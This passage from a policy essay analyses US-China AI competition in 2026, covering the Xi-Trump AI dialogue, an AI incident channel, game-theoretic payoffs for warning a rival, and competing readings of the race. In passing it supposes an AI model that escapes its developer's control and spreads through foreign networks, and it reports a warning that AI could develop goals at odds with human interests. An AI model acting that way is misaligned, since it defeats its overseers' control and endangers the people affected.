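Xi's public statements are more favourable to limits. In July 2026 he called for shared governance rules and technical standards for AI. At the September summit he said the technology must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026), and he repeated this in Shenzhen.

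Xi's statements don't show that China would accept a strict limit checked by inspectors. A government could promise to keep AI under human control while its companies developed it as fast as they could, and Xi risks little by calling for common rules if he expects the United States to refuse them.

In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The warning suggests that at least some people near the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously, which removes one reason for deadlock. But the essay did not call for slower development, and it may express the journal's own view more than a change of policy.

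Chinese companies have talked openly about using AI to improve AI. Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs got the impression that these companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not AI far beyond human ability. If so, they may see the prize and the danger as smaller than many American researchers do.

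### Whether there is one race

Some analysts argue that China is much more interested in using AI widely than in building superintelligence. The best evidence is its industrial policy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies have also spent less on computing than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years, while Amazon expected to spend about $100 billion, mostly on AI, in 2025 alone.

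If this argument is right, the two countries are in at least two competitions with different payoffs. In the competition to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices, each government would rather both countries go ahead than both hold back. This is a deadlock, but a harmless one, because neither side wants a treaty against useful software. In the competition for superintelligence, China might be content to hold back whatever the United States did, which would give it the payoffs of a harmony game. American fears that China is racing to build superintelligence would then be mistaken.

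There are other explanations for China's lower spending. Export controls limit what its companies can buy, and a follower can save money by copying the leader's methods. A country that uses AI widely would already have many of the chips and engineers it needed to pursue superintelligence later. So even an American official who believed China had no such plans today might want a way to tell if its plans changed.

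### The dialogue and the incident channel

During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. According to the White House, both sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump uses that name for AI in general, so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" does not imply a focus on AI far beyond human ability. The State Council's English text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both announcements.

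The channel came from an American proposal for alerts about incidents serious enough to threaten national security. But the White House did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

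Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the dialogue but said that it must not "drift toward global governance". That condition still leaves room for a bilateral agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 without any global authority, and the United States and China could in principle limit AI in the same way.

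It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange due in November. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but neither Bessent's account of the meeting nor the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions a separate session or any exchange of testing practices.

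Bessent did report one agreement, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account does not mention the new agreement. It records Xi's call for coordination against AI's security risks and Trump's call for more cooperation on "super intelligence", but describes no mechanism.

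None of these steps slows either country down, so two governments with deadlock preferences could take all of them. The military promise would be almost impossible to verify, because an outside observer can't see whether a person approved an order. It may hold anyway, since each government has its own reasons to keep its commanders in charge. But each side would be tempted to break the promise if machines that act without waiting for people began to win battles.

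An exchange of testing practices would reveal a little more about preferences, because each side would have to show how well it understands its own models. An offer that required a sacrifice would reveal much more, such as admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre or delaying a powerful model until both sides had tested it. Neither government has announced anything like that.

### Why rivals in a deadlock still warn each other

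Countries can be in deadlock over how fast to develop AI and in a different game over accidents. Suppose each country will have one serious AI incident, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and spreads through foreign computer networks. A country that warns the other loses 1 point through embarrassment and leaked secrets, but saves the other 3 points. The country giving the warning gets no benefit from it if the damage would stay abroad, but an early warning saves it 2 points if the damage would spread back.

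| | T (only the rival warns) | R (both warn) | P (neither warns) | S (warns alone) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage stays abroad | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Damage spreads back | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |

If the damage would spread back, each country does best to warn the other, regardless of what the other does. If the damage would stay abroad, each is tempted to keep quiet, but grim trigger can sustain the warnings if the discount factor is at least 1/3, because the gain from keeping quiet is small compared with the value of continuing to exchange warnings. Both results hold whether or not the two countries want to limit the race.

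The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements of this kind while still building nuclear weapons. They set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 and 1972 they agreed on measures to prevent accidental nuclear war and dangerous encounters between their ships. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing likewise need a habit of talking before an AI crisis begins.

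The two governments can also share an interest in preventing misuse by other groups. Neither gains if terrorists use AI to make a biological weapon, just as neither superpower wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Agreeing on what the two governments do to each other is much harder. Bessent has complained about the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Both governments could promise to keep hacking tools from criminals without giving up their own.

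Making a race safer can also make it more attractive. A government with the starting estimates in the first table prefers a limit to a race by 3, because it puts the benefit of faster progress at 7 and the extra danger at 10. If an incident channel reduced that danger to 6, the government would prefer the race by 1. The channel could have the opposite effect if it carried enough warnings to convince both governments that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

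### What each reading would predict

The evidence supports at least four readings, which differ in how the two governments would respond to a limit on the speed of AI development if inspections could reliably verify compliance.

| Reading | United States | China | Response to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock on both sides | Prefers the race | Prefers the race | Both refuse |
| Asymmetric game | Prefers the race | Prefers the limit | Only China accepts |
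| Stag hunt with low trust | Prefers the limit to everything else | Prefers the limit to everything else | Both accept and keep to it |
| A race promoted by companies | Fears a sprint that China is not making | Mainly wants wide use | China accepts; the United States might once it knew China's aims |

One argument that the two governments are in deadlock is that they have discussed almost everything except slowing down. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the September summit launched the dialogue but left the competition over technology unresolved. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the next meeting, and *Qiushi* warned about human survival without proposing a slower pace. This record fits Oye's advice to consider deadlock first. But two governments that wanted a limit and could not verify one might have behaved in much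 the same way.

The asymmetric reading explains why Xi asks for common rules while Trump resists them. A leading country that expects to win has more to lose from an equal limit than a follower does, even if both care equally about relative gains. Of the four readings, this one best fits the public statements of late 2026. It is weakest on China's side, because a follower can endorse a limit it knows the leader will reject. If American officials became less confident of their lead, they might come to prefer a limit, as Britain did when it accepted naval equality with the richer United States in 1922. China might also lose interest in limits as it caught up.

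To show that the competition is a stag hunt, one would need evidence that American leaders would hold back if they were sure that China had, and there is very little. Supporters of the stag hunt can point to Bessent, who says American companies must stay ahead because that is the best defence against dangerous Chinese AI. Jervis associated defensive reasons for arming with the stag hunt. Both presidents have also said that AI needs careful handling. But governments nearly always describe their weapons as defensive, and the Action Plan's goal is dominance, which is not a defensive aim.

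The last reading puts more weight on who benefits from talk of a race. An American AI company can use the fear of China to ask for lighter regulation, cheaper electricity and government contracts, whether or not China is trying to build superintelligence. The naval scare of 1909 is a precedent. Herbert Mulliner, the managing director of a company that made naval guns, was one of the people who had warned the British Admiralty that Germany was expanding its capacity to arm battleships.

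Mulliner stood to profit from the orders, but not all of his information was false, and Germany really was building a fleet to use against Britain. Amodei also fits this reading poorly, since he runs one of the leading companies and has asked for a slowdown. The reading explains the speed of the race more convincingly than its existence. American companies would compete with one another even if China had no AI industry, so part of what they describe as a race against China is a race among themselves, which the American government could slow without a treaty.
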